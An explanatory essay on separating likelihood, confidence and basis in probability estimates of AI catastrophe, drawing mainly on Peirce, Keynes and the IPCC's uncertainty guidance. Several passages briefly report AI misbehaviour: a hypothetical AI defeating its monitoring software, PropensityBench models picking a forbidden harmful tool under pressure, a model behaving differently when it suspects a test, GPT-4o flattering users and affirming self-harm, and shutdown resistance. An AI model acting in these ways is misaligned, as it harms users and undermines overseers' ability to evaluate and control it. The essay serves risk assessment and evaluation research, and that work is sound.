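# Stating likelihood and confidence separately in estimates of AI catastrophe

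## What an AI catastrophe estimate says and leaves out

An AI catastrophe estimate is a numerical probability that artificial intelligence will cause an extreme disaster, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of these estimates concern misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to count. In a 2026 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn observes that experts often rely on their best guesses because they lack empirical evidence.

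A premise chain is one way to put some order into the guessing. The analyst splits the catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies. Joe Carlsmith's well-known estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has this form. An invented chain with three premises shows how it works:

| Premise | Probability | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system can defeat the software that monitors it | 0.8 | Measured: it succeeded in 80 of 100 laboratory trials |
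| Given that, companies put the system in charge of vital infrastructure | 0.5 | Modelled: a calculation from assumptions about cost and adoption |
| Given both, the system turns on its operators and a catastrophe follows | 0.1 | Judged: one specialist's estimate |

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the headline is "a 4% risk". The result would be the same if the 0.1 was measured, the 0.5 modelled and the 0.8 judged, or if one person guessed all three, so readers can't tell from the 4% how each factor was obtained.

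This matters because some factors are more uncertain than others. Suppose the specialist admits that the 0.1 could as easily be 0.01 or 0.5. The product then ranges from 0.004 to 0.2, a fifty-fold difference. By contrast, chance variation in the 100 trials gives the first factor a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.87, which moves the product only between 0.036 and 0.043. Ten thousand more trials would make the estimate look much more scientific but would hardly make the final figure more precise.

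The words "given that" in the table mark a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. In symbols, the chain is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where the bar means "given". The 0.5 would be the wrong number to use if the analyst had estimated it for AI systems in general, because companies may hesitate to hand a power grid to a system that they know can defeat its monitors. If they would do so only one time in five, the product falls to 0.016.

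Even if every factor is right, the 4% covers only the route that the three premises describe. It leaves out any catastrophe that happens without anyone defeating a monitor. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this kind of doubt "ontological", meaning doubt about whether an analyst has chosen the right variables and categories.

### Where the numbers come from

The first premise in the table rests on a capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do. The third depends partly on what the system tends to do when it has the choice, which a propensity evaluation tests. Success in a capability evaluation is weak evidence of propensity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system's ability to complete a task does not establish when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the conditions of its deployment would let any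 harm follow. Capability and propensity also interact, so a performance score can reflect both. In an example from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. The same paper notes that researchers have worked-out models for relating a system's abilities to the difficulty of a task, while most measures of propensity only average how often a tendency appears.

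Measured numbers are therefore scarcer at the end of the chain than at the beginning. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities in AI safety, says that assessing loss-of-control risk is still much more prediction than empirical science. It adds that recent experiments have measured some of the abilities involved, such as resistance to shutdown.

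When analysts lack measurements, they rely on models and judgement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Inductive estimates extrapolate from past observations of similar events, deductive estimates follow from a model of how the world works, and subjective estimates rest on the forecaster's judgement. A single estimate can combine these types. For example, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts but none large enough to end civilisation, so they extrapolate from the small impacts to the large ones using a model of how frequency falls with size.

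Some probabilities based on judgement are produced more carefully than others. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. The organisers fix the wording of the question, choose people with relevant knowledge, give them the evidence, and record and combine their answers by rules set in advance. A number offered in an interview is also a judgement, but it doesn't go through this procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that no procedure helps with estimates of extinction from AI, because there is no comparable past event or tested theory for the judgement to draw on. They would keep such estimates out of public policy altogether. Lohn allows that subjective assessment may be the best evidence available, and wants analysts to use other tools alongside it. Whichever view is right about what to do with a poorly supported number, readers need to know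 that it is poorly supported.

### Likelihood, confidence and basis

If a coin has landed heads 500 times in a thousand tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. An engineer with nothing to go on might also give a 50% chance that an untested device from an unknown company will work.

The two statements give the same likelihood, meaning the probability assigned to an outcome, regardless of its basis. They differ in confidence, which is a rating of how well supported a statement is. They also differ in basis, because the coin's 50% comes from measurement and the device's comes from judgment.

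Laplace's rule of succession illustrates the difference in confidence. It estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s successes in n trials. This gives exactly 1/2 for both the coin (501/1002) and the device, which has had no trials. If each then succeeds ten times in a row, the coin's estimate rises to 511/1012, or about 50.5%, while the device's rises to 11/12, or about 92%. Somebody who had to place a single bet before any more trials could treat the two alike, but the difference would matter to somebody deciding whether to pay for a test first.

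The contrast between likelihood and confidence differs from the one between randomness and ignorance, because a probability can express either randomness or ignorance. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that an analyst treats as irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more information could supply. In Lohn's brief, a player has seen only three faces of a die. The uncertainty about the roll is aleatory, while the uncertainty about the other three faces is epistemic because turning the die over would settle it. The classification depends on the analysis. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, even a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, so uncertainty that is aleatory in one model can be epistemic in another. The engineer's 50% expresses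 only ignorance, but it is still a likelihood and still needs a separate note on how little evidence supports it.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) offers a closer match in its distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty concerns the fact or number itself, and a probability or a range can express it. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the knowledge behind that fact or number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Its guidance lets authors base a likelihood on expert elicitation, so a likelihood need not be a measurement.

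### The same basis with different support

Whether an estimate is measured, modelled or judged does not settle how much confidence it deserves, since one judgment can have support that another lacks. A forecaster who has called many elections accurately can put 70% on the next one without showing any working, and that record gives others a reason to believe the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the record would not support the same forecaster's prediction that aliens will land within a year, because skill at forecasting elections gives no reason to expect skill at forecasting alien landings.

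Modelled numbers differ in the same way. The asteroid calculation describes a physical system and is supported by thousands of observations. AI as Normal Technology compares it with attempts to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need. Several of these assume that a machine would need about as many computations as a human brain, and then also assume how many computations a brain performs. Both methods produce a number, but the assumptions behind the second are far less well supported.

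Numbers described as measured deserve the closest look, because that label makes readers trust them. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how often language models choose a harmful course when a safe one is available. Each scenario gave a model a task and two tools, and told it that both would achieve the same result. The researchers warned the model against using one tool and described the damage it would do. The permitted tool then kept returning errors while the pressure to finish increased, for instance through deadlines or resource shortages. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, scored 15.8% for choosing the forbidden tool. When the researchers gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, the score rose to 59.3%.

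Neither 0.158 nor 0.593 measures the probability that a deployed system will break a safety rule, which depends on real tools, real consequences and a mixture of circumstances that nobody has sampled. Yet an analyst could enter either figure in the chain and truthfully label it "measured", and nothing suggests that the researchers measured either badly. The experiment is good evidence that the behaviour depends on superficial cues, but weak evidence of how often it occurs in the world.

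Some systems make the problem worse by behaving differently when tested. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the output of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. The institute also says that evaluations tend to understate extreme risks, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system might do. In April 2025, OpenAI's own tests reportedly missed how excessively its GPT-4o model flattered and agreed with users, even affirming self-harm in some cases.

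None of this by itself justifies a higher probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. If the analyst of the toy chain learns that the 80 successes came from an unusually easy laboratory set-up, confidence in the first factor should fall at once. Whether and how far the 0.8 itself should fall depends on what monitoring looks like outside the laboratory.

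### Peirce and Keynes on the weight of evidence

In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that to express a state of belief properly, "not one number but two are requisite", the first depending on the inferred probability and the second on the amount of knowledge behind it. He gave the example of a bean taken from a bag and hidden under a thimble. An observer judges its colour by drawing other beans from the bag, looking at each and putting it back. Drawing one white bean and one black suggests an even chance that the hidden bean is white. A thousand draws that split about equally suggest the same chance, but give the observer far better reason to rely on it.

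Peirce went further than most later writers. He thought that when we have no knowledge at all, the second number, the amount of knowledge behind an estimate, overwhelms the first, the probability itself, and calling the chance even is meaningless. His example was the hair colour of the inhabitants of Saturn. If total ignorance gives a probability of one half, then the colour has a one-half chance of lying in any region of a chart of all possible colours. Two regions that do not overlap would each have a probability of one half, and so would a larger region containing both. But the larger region's probability must be at least the sum of the other two, which is one, so the assumption contradicts itself. Peirce rejected Laplace's rule because it turns ignorance into an even chance, and he would have rejected the engineer's 50% for the untested device for the same reason.

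John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight. The probability of a conclusion depends on how the favourable evidence compares with the unfavourable, while the weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is in total. A relevant new finding always adds weight, whether it raises the probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. In Keynes's example, one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls and another holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for it has more weight in the first. Keynes returned to the point in a footnote to his later *General Theory*, where he explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable". *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) takes that footnote as its starting point.

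Keynes denied that a weightier argument is more likely to be right, since a probability worked out correctly from little evidence is still correct relative to that evidence. He doubted that weight mattered much in practice, and he could find no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence and act. He also thought that the weights of two arguments cannot always be compared. They can be if both arguments support the same conclusion and one includes all the evidence of the other and more, but there may be no answer if the conclusions differ or the evidence does not overlap. In the toy chain, a set of laboratory trials, an economic model and a specialist's opinion support three different premises, so rating all three on one scale of confidence involves comparisons that Keynes thought often impossible.

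Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical reviewers make such comparisons anyway, using published rules. We can test their methods, and the published AI estimates, by asking whether the 0.1 and the 0.8 behind the 4% would still look equally well supported, and whether a reader would learn that the 80 successes took place in a laboratory.

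## The IPCC's rules for stating likelihood and confidence

The IPCC's authors judge what the published research on climate change supports, and the IPCC does no research of its own. The authors work in three groups, one on the physical science, one on the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and one on cutting emissions. A physicist and an economist may mean different things by "probably", so the IPCC gives all its authors the same set of terms. The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for using them.

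Two earlier documents had attempted the same thing. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, but only two of the three groups took it up, according to O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* (2022). Its successor, from the IPCC (2005), put numbers on confidence as well as likelihood, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and "medium confidence" about 5 in 10. The groups still used different methods. The physical scientists mostly used likelihood, the second group mixed the two scales, and the third used neither and only described the evidence and agreement. After press scrutiny of errors in the fourth assessment report, the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures in *Climate change assessments* (2010). It recommended, among other things, that the IPCC stop using the confidence scale to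 assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The 2010 Note kept the five confidence levels but removed their numbers. The IPCC used the Note for its fifth and sixth reports, and its *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on assessment methods still cites it.

### Evidence, agreement and confidence

A team of authors starts with a finding, meaning a conclusion it may put in its chapter's summary. It rates the evidence for the finding as limited, medium or robust, based on the evidence's type (such as theory, observations, model results or expert judgment), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. The team also rates agreement among scientists in the field, not just within the team, as low, medium or high. Consistent evidence doesn't guarantee agreement, since three small,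 poor studies can reach the same result without persuading other scientists.

The team uses these two ratings to judge its confidence, which can be very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence tends to rise with evidence and agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues give no formula and allow different confidence levels for the same pair of ratings. If evidence is robust and agreement is high, the team reports either a confidence level or a probability. If only one of the two is that strong, it reports one of these when it can. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports only the evidence and agreement ratings.

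Reporting "limited evidence, low agreement" is thus different from reporting "low confidence". Under the IPCC's rules, teams should save low and very low confidence for matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting the finding. Alexander, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of the fifth report's volume on physical science, had low confidence in attributing the causes of Antarctic ice loss over the previous two decades because scientific understanding was low. When the evidence is overwhelming, teams can drop the ratings and state a fact, as the same summary does in calling the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

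Confidence in this sense is broader than Keynes's weight of evidence. A new study that contradicts all the others adds weight, but it may lower an IPCC team's confidence, because the evidence is less consistent and scientists may now disagree.

### Likelihood and what it can rest on

The team can add or substitute a likelihood if the evidence lets it put a probability on the finding. The scale has seven terms. The middle one, "about as likely as not", covers probabilities from 33% to 66%, and the other six form pairs:

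| Term for a high probability | Range | Opposite term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66% or more | Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very likely | 90% or more | Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Virtually certain | 99% or more | Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a narrower range, such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution to these terms when a team knows enough to give one.

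Likelihood is not reserved for measured quantities, nor confidence for opinions. A likelihood may rest on models or, as noted earlier, on expert elicitation, and the evidence behind a confidence level may include observations. Even a likelihood with statistics behind it usually involves some judgment. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier 2023) traces an example from the fifth report, which found that greenhouse gases had likely caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010. The IPCC took the smallest range compatible with the 90% intervals in two studies and called it "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC chose that weaker term using its own judgment, since it did not come from either study.

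Those two studies used classical statistics, in which a 90% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated uses. This doesn't mean there is a 90% probability that the true value lies in this particular interval. Other IPCC likelihoods come from Bayesian studies, which do give such a probability, by updating an initial estimate (a "prior") with data. The IPCC uses the same words for both. Dethier concludes that readers can learn from "likely" only how well a hypothesis scores on the best available method of comparing it with the evidence. This makes results from different methods easier to combine, but it also makes it harder to know how to act on a likelihood, for instance whether to bet on it.

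IPCC authors usually give a finding either a likelihood or a confidence level, not both. The 2013 summary states with medium confidence that the 11-year solar cycle influences climate fluctuations in some regions, but gives no probability. "Medium" here doesn't mean 50%. The same summary states that it is "extremely likely" that human influence has been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century, without giving a confidence level.

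When IPCC authors state a likelihood without a confidence level, they imply that their confidence is high or very high. If they have less confidence in a likelihood, they should say so. A reader who knows this rule can therefore infer the confidence level from a likelihood stated alone, but can't infer a likelihood from a confidence level stated alone.

Under the IPCC's rules, authors must not use "about as likely as not", the middle term of the likelihood scale, to express a lack of knowledge. The engineer in the earlier example, who gives an untested device a 50% chance of working, would have to report limited evidence instead. By contrast, the IPCC had evidence that the chances were fairly even when it found in 2013, with medium confidence, that warming by the end of this century in the highest of four emissions scenarios is about as likely as not to exceed 4°C above the 1850–1900 level.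 For that scenario, the summary gives a likely range of 2.6°C to 4.8°C above the 1986–2005 average, which was itself about 0.6°C above the 1850–1900 level. Measured from 1850–1900, the range is therefore roughly 3.2°C to 5.4°C, with 4°C well inside it.

### Criteria A to F

Mastrandrea and colleagues also list six situations, lettered A to F, to help a team choose what to report about a variable:

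| Criterion | What the team can establish | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | Little: the variable is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
| B | The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C | An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
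| D | A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood, which should have high or very high confidence |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, which should have high or very high confidence |

Suppose a team is projecting annual rainfall in a valley. If it can't tell whether the valley will get wetter or drier, criterion A applies, and the team describes what would raise or lower rainfall. Under B, it knows that rainfall will increase and explains why it doesn't expect a decrease. Under C, it can say that the increase will be tens of millimetres, not hundreds. If that figure depends heavily on one assumption, say about sea temperatures, the team also rates its confidence in the assumption.

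Under D the team gives a range of 20 to 60 millimetres and explains what determines each end. Under E it can say that an increase of more than 30 millimetres is likely. It should also consider giving the probability of other outcomes, especially extreme ones, because an unlikely flood may matter more to the valley's residents than the most probable change. Under F it can give the full probability distribution.

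The 2005 guidance had a similar list but ordered it from less confident and less probabilistic statements to more, which tied a statement's precision to the support for it. The 2010 guidance offers the criteria as alternatives and makes support a separate condition for E and F. Both may use expert judgment, and F explicitly allows a formal survey of expert views. But even a perfectly run survey would fail the condition if the experts had little evidence to draw on or disagreed about what it meant. Their answers would produce a smooth curve that deserved low confidence.

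### How a team reaches and explains its ratings

The rating words don't show why a team chose them, so each finding needs a traceable account, which is a passage in the chapter describing the evidence and agreement behind the finding and how the team evaluated them. It may cover the team's standards of evidence, its assumptions, and how it reconciled conflicting lines of evidence. In the 2013 summary, the numbers in curly brackets after each paragraph give the chapter sections that contain these accounts.

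Groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it, and earlier estimates can anchor later ones. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest asking each member of a team to write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before any discussion. Otherwise the group may never properly discuss an important dissenting view, and its range may be too narrow. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete or mistaken understanding of how a system works. A 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so a team might state a probability both ways.

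Some findings depend on others. A team might be very confident that the collapse of an ice sheet would flood a coastal city, yet have little idea whether the ice sheet will collapse. A single low rating for "the city will flood" would hide the part that scientists understand well. The Note's rule is to evaluate the cause and the effect separately, and to report the certainty of the conditional finding on its own. Similarly, the statement about 4°C in the 2013 temperature projections is conditional on a particular path of emissions, and the summary gives no probability that emissions will follow that path.

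The rule applies naturally to a chain of premises. But confidence levels can't be multiplied as probabilities can, and the Note gives no procedure for combining a "high" and a "low" into one rating for the whole chain.

### The 2013 statement on climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Alexander and colleagues describe it in one sentence with three parts, each with its own likelihood and confidence:

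| Climate sensitivity | Likelihood | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1.5°C and 4.5°C | Likely | 66–100% | High |
| Below 1°C | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | High |
| Above 6°C | Very unlikely | 0–10% | Medium |

The three parts of the sentence limit the probabilities but don't fix them. The true value could have a 66% chance of lying in the central range, a 5% chance of being below 1°C, a 10% chance of being above 6°C, and a 19% chance of being between 1°C and 1.5°C or between 4.5°C and 6°C. It could also have a 95% chance of lying in the central range. Both versions fit the sentence, so it gives much less information than the full distribution described in criterion F.

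A footnote adds that the report could not give a best estimate, because different lines of evidence and studies did not agree on a value. The IPCC (2007) had given one of about 3°C. The later report drew on more evidence but withdrew the single number, while still finding enough support for a range.

In 2007 the IPCC said only that values of climate sensitivity substantially above 4.5°C could not be excluded. Its 2013 report went further, putting the chance of a value above 6°C at no more than 10%, with medium confidence. Read strictly, criterion E rules this out, since it says a likelihood should have high or very high confidence. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, which the heads of the three groups wrote to explain the new rules, repeats the restriction. Yet the rules also let authors leave out a high confidence rating, and authors would hardly need that permission if a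 likelihood could never have a lower one. Stating the weaker confidence seems better than saying nothing about the most dangerous values or giving the 10% as though it were as well supported as the 5%.

The medium confidence applies to the whole claim that a value above 6°C is very unlikely, not to the value itself. Under the 2005 scale, it would have meant that the claim had a 50% chance of being correct. A reader might then have tried to combine the two numbers, by giving the 10% limit half the weight and some other figure the rest. Since 2010 the confidence levels have had no numbers attached, so there is no second number to combine. Medium confidence here means that the limit at the high end has weaker support than the one at the low end, and is less reliable.

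In a nearby sentence, the IPCC calls a transient climate response above 3°C "extremely unlikely" and gives no confidence level. The transient climate response is the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. By the rule about omissions, this claim has at least high confidence, and so more support than the claim about 6°C, but a reader who didn't know the rule could easily think that nobody had rated it.

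Readers can't tell from either scale whether these numbers were measured, modelled or judged. The sensitivity estimates draw on ancient climates, recent warming, the effects of volcanic eruptions and climate models. Dethier notes that the underlying studies were Bayesian, with priors taken from expert judgment in some cases and from observations or the spread of model results in others. "Likely (high confidence)" would look the same whichever of these had contributed most. The InterAcademy Council had asked authors to state the basis of each probability, such as measurement, expert judgment or model runs. In its reply the IPCC pointed to the requirement for high confidence, but that requirement doesn't show what a probability is based on. The Note has no label for basis, so a reader who wants to know where the 10% came from has to follow the reference in curly brackets to Box 12.2 of the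 full report.

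## How authors and readers have used the IPCC's scales

In 2017 Katharine Mach and colleagues, many of whom had helped to write or run IPCC assessments, compared the fourth report with the fifth, which was written under the 2010 rules. The fifth report's summaries used more rating words, relied more on the confidence scale and contained fewer findings with low ratings. Teams also differed over how confidence relates to likelihood, and often didn't tell readers which view they took. Mach and colleagues attributed some of the choices between scales to "somewhat arbitrary" preferences of groups and disciplines.

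*Uncertainty* notes that Scott Janzwood extended this count in 2020 to three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. Summaries in the fourth report averaged 4.3 rating words a page, while the two special reports from 2019 had about 11. Confidence levels made up 79% to 98.5% of the rating words in the three summaries. Janzwood also searched the chapters behind the summaries, where ratings of evidence and agreement were common. The summaries left out almost all of these, along with almost all low ratings of any kind. Someone who reads only a summary therefore sees the better-supported findings and could easily think the whole field is equally well understood.

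The choice of scale also varied with the authors' field. In the report on 1.5°C, 71% of the likelihood terms appeared in a single chapter, whose team included 42% of the report's authors from the physical-science group. Habit may explain part of this, but physical scientists also assess more numerical evidence.

### What authors take the scales to mean

Janzwood also interviewed 14 people, most of them authors from four chapters of the land and ocean reports. They said the summaries lacked low ratings because space was short and because governments approve each summary line by line. One author thought governments could fairly ask why they were being told about things in which the scientists had low confidence.

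Most of the interviewees converted evidence and agreement into confidence more or less by formula, although the Note gives none. Two thought a confidence level adds something to evidence and agreement, because the authors are then vouching for the finding and not just describing the literature. Most held that a likelihood is the result of a model or statistical study and that confidence is a separate judgment about the finding, but one treated "very confident" and "very likely" as expressing about the same degree of trust. The interviewees also disagreed about whether a likelihood stated alone implies high confidence, as the Note says it does.

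Some departures from the rules were simple mistakes. The land report says that large changes in land use and crop choice "will likely be necessary", without meaning a specific probability. One author described wanting to use "likely" in its ordinary sense and having to find another phrase. Authors do this work on top of their normal jobs, and some teams added the ratings only after they had written the text. The sample is limited, though, because only two of its 14 members had worked on a physical-science report, where likelihood terms are most common.

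In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues sent an online survey to scientists working on the sixth round of IPCC reports (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). The survey was opened by 346 of them, though many skipped questions. Of the 16 physical scientists who answered, 13 (81%) said they followed the Note's guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists. One respondent wrote that social scientists struggle to fit human choices and values into the confidence language. Another asked how likely it is that mainstream economics is right about things, a question the likelihood scale was not designed to answer.

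The survey also asked what confidence level authors would give to various combinations of evidence and agreement. When both were low, only 12% chose the option of giving none, although the Note normally requires this. The survey's format may have encouraged people to pick a level, but many authors seem not to know or accept this rule.

### How readers translate the words

The same survey comes close to testing whether people keep the two scales apart. Kause and colleagues showed each author the terms "likely" and "very unlikely", once with high confidence and once with medium, and asked for the range of probabilities that each phrase conveyed. The official range for "likely" is 66–100% at any level of confidence, so changing the confidence should have made no difference. It made a large one. The table gives the share of answers that fell entirely inside the official range:

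| Term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

With "medium confidence", both ends of the authors' ranges moved towards 50%, and the ranges became about three percentage points wider. Placing the phrase in a real IPCC sentence narrowed the ranges slightly, from an average of 21.4 points to 19.4, although the paper's abstract states the opposite. The scoring was strict (an answer of 60–90% for "likely" counted as wrong), but it was equally strict in both columns, so it doesn't explain the drop between them. These scientists, who write the reports, seem to have moved the probability itself towards 50% because the support was weaker.

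It is less clear how ministers, journalists or the public treat likelihood and confidence ratings given together. Kause and colleagues cite psychological experiments suggesting that a confidence level can change how likely an event seems, but they surveyed only experts.

The evidence is better on how the public reads likelihood words by themselves. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in several countries to turn the IPCC's terms into numbers. Kause and colleagues report that the answers varied widely, leaned towards what people already believed about the climate, and tended towards the middle of the scale. Other experiments found more disagreement about positive terms such as "likely" than about negative ones such as "unlikely". Budescu recommended printing the numbers next to the word every time. Specialists may also benefit from this, since Kause and colleagues illustrate the advice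 with "very likely (66–100%)", which is the range for "likely".

Governments read the ratings with their own interests in mind. According to *Uncertainty*, Saudi Arabia slowed the 2021 session that approved the sixth report's physical-science summary by repeatedly challenging wording that did not come from the official scales, including "unequivocally". Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain" that land will keep warming more than the ocean when they could have stated it as a fact. O'Reilly suspects that authors now add more confidence ratings partly because they expect such challenges.

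### Nested ranges

Much of the confusion arises because it is unclear what a confidence level describes. Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill illustrated this in 2018 with the 2013 report's statement on climate sensitivity, which gives high confidence that the value is likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The probability of a value outside that range is then at most 34%, so the probability of a value above 6°C is also at most 34%, presumably with high confidence. But the same statement puts the probability of a value above 6°C at no more than 10%, with medium confidence. If confidence described the outcome "above 6°C", that outcome would have two different confidence levels.

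Their solution is to attach confidence to the probability range. For example, there could be very strong evidence that the chance is below about a third, but only fairly strong evidence that it is below a tenth. A wider range warrants more confidence because it rules out fewer values.

A team using this method starts with a set of probability distributions for the unknown quantity and sorts them by plausibility. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill give a toy example, retold in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, in which two distributions are the most plausible and three more form a second tier. The most plausible pair give a value above 6°C almost no chance and just under 10%. The other three figures below are invented to complete the calculation:

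| Distribution | Plausibility | Chance of a value above 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Highest | 0% |
| B | Highest | 9% |
| C | Second tier | 3% |
| D | Second tier | 14% |
| E | Second tier | 28% |

For a medium-confidence statement, the team uses only A and B, which give a range of 0–9%, or "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. For a high-confidence statement it uses all five, which give a range of 0–28%, or "unlikely". In symbols, if L is the set of distributions used at a given confidence level, the range for an outcome x runs from the smallest to the largest p(x) among the distributions p in L. Each higher level adds distributions to those from the level below, so the range can widen but never narrow.

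On Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's account, a set of findings is consistent if some nested family of probability distributions could produce all of them, which gives editors something definite to check. They also think confidence can inform decisions. If two policies rest on equally likely findings, it seems reasonable to prefer the one with more evidence behind it. They point out that the IPCC's first, second, third and fifth reports all gave the same likely range for climate sensitivity, so the likelihood alone would not show that research had grown enormously between 1990 and 2013.

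### Harris's criticism and a possible reply

Harris, in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, argues that the IPCC could not use this model coherently, and asks what the distributions represent. If they are rival hypotheses about a real physical chance, confidence is the authors' degree of belief that the true distribution is in the set. Harris accepts that this makes sense but finds that it doesn't fit the climate case, because the spread in estimates of climate sensitivity comes mostly from incomplete knowledge, not randomness.

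Alternatively, each distribution could be a reasonable state of belief given all the evidence. But scientists have hardly ever produced such distributions, even for climate sensitivity, and Harris knows of no principled way to rank them. Keynes's weight of evidence, which Helgeson, Bradley and Hill had used to explain confidence, also can't explain it on this reading, because every distribution takes account of the same evidence and so has the same weight. In the toy example, the team moved from medium to high confidence without learning anything.

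The remaining option is to sort the distributions that scientists have already published, and a footnote by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill suggests they had this in mind. Harris objects that each published distribution usually rests on one kind of evidence, such as ancient climates or recent warming, so it represents nobody's overall belief. The right response to partial evidence is to combine it. Suppose the odds that climate sensitivity is below 2°C start out even, and each of two independent studies would alone cut the probability to 20%. Each study divides the odds by four, so together they reduce the odds to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. A nested range containing the two studies' separate distributions would still give 20%.

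One of Harris's reviewers suggested treating each study as an imperfect expert and using confidence to record which experts seem most reliable. Harris replies that each study covers only part of the evidence, and that ranking the studies is no substitute for combining what they found. This seems right for climate sensitivity, where the sixth report did combine its lines of evidence and arrived at a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. But the consistency check still applies, because anyone who says "at least 66% inside the range" must also accept "at most 34% outside it", wherever the numbers came from.

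Dethier reads the IPCC's likelihoods as scores for how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, which partly answers Harris. Harris assumes that a likelihood must be either a physical chance or somebody's belief, and Dethier argues that in practice it is neither. For example, the sixth report used three studies of human-caused warming in 2010–2019, with 5–95% ranges of 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C. The first was Bayesian and the second classical, yet the IPCC merged all three into one "likely" range of 0.8–1.3°C.

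If likelihoods are only scores, authors could sort published distributions without pretending that each was a complete belief. This reply gives the ranges a meaning, but such scores are a poor guide to action, which removes much of the reason for wanting the ranges. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill proposed their model largely to make the IPCC's ratings usable in decisions.

Dethier also suggests when to adjust the likelihood and when to adjust the confidence. Authors often know that a study has ignored some source of error. If they are fairly sure that including it would weaken the result, they should lower the likelihood, as the IPCC did when it downgraded results on greenhouse warming from "very likely" to "likely". If they can't tell whether including it would strengthen or weaken the result, they should keep the likelihood and lower the confidence. IPCC authors don't consistently follow this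 rule, but it is simple enough for others to adopt.

### The seventh report

The IPCC left the Note unchanged for its sixth report so that the ratings would match those in the fifth. It began its seventh round of assessment in 2023 and does not seem to have published a revised note. Its February 2026 workshop on assessment methods was to recommend how to strengthen the assessments, including their treatment of uncertainty, with systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a published procedure. The IPCC (2026) announced that the recommendations would guide the next report's authors.

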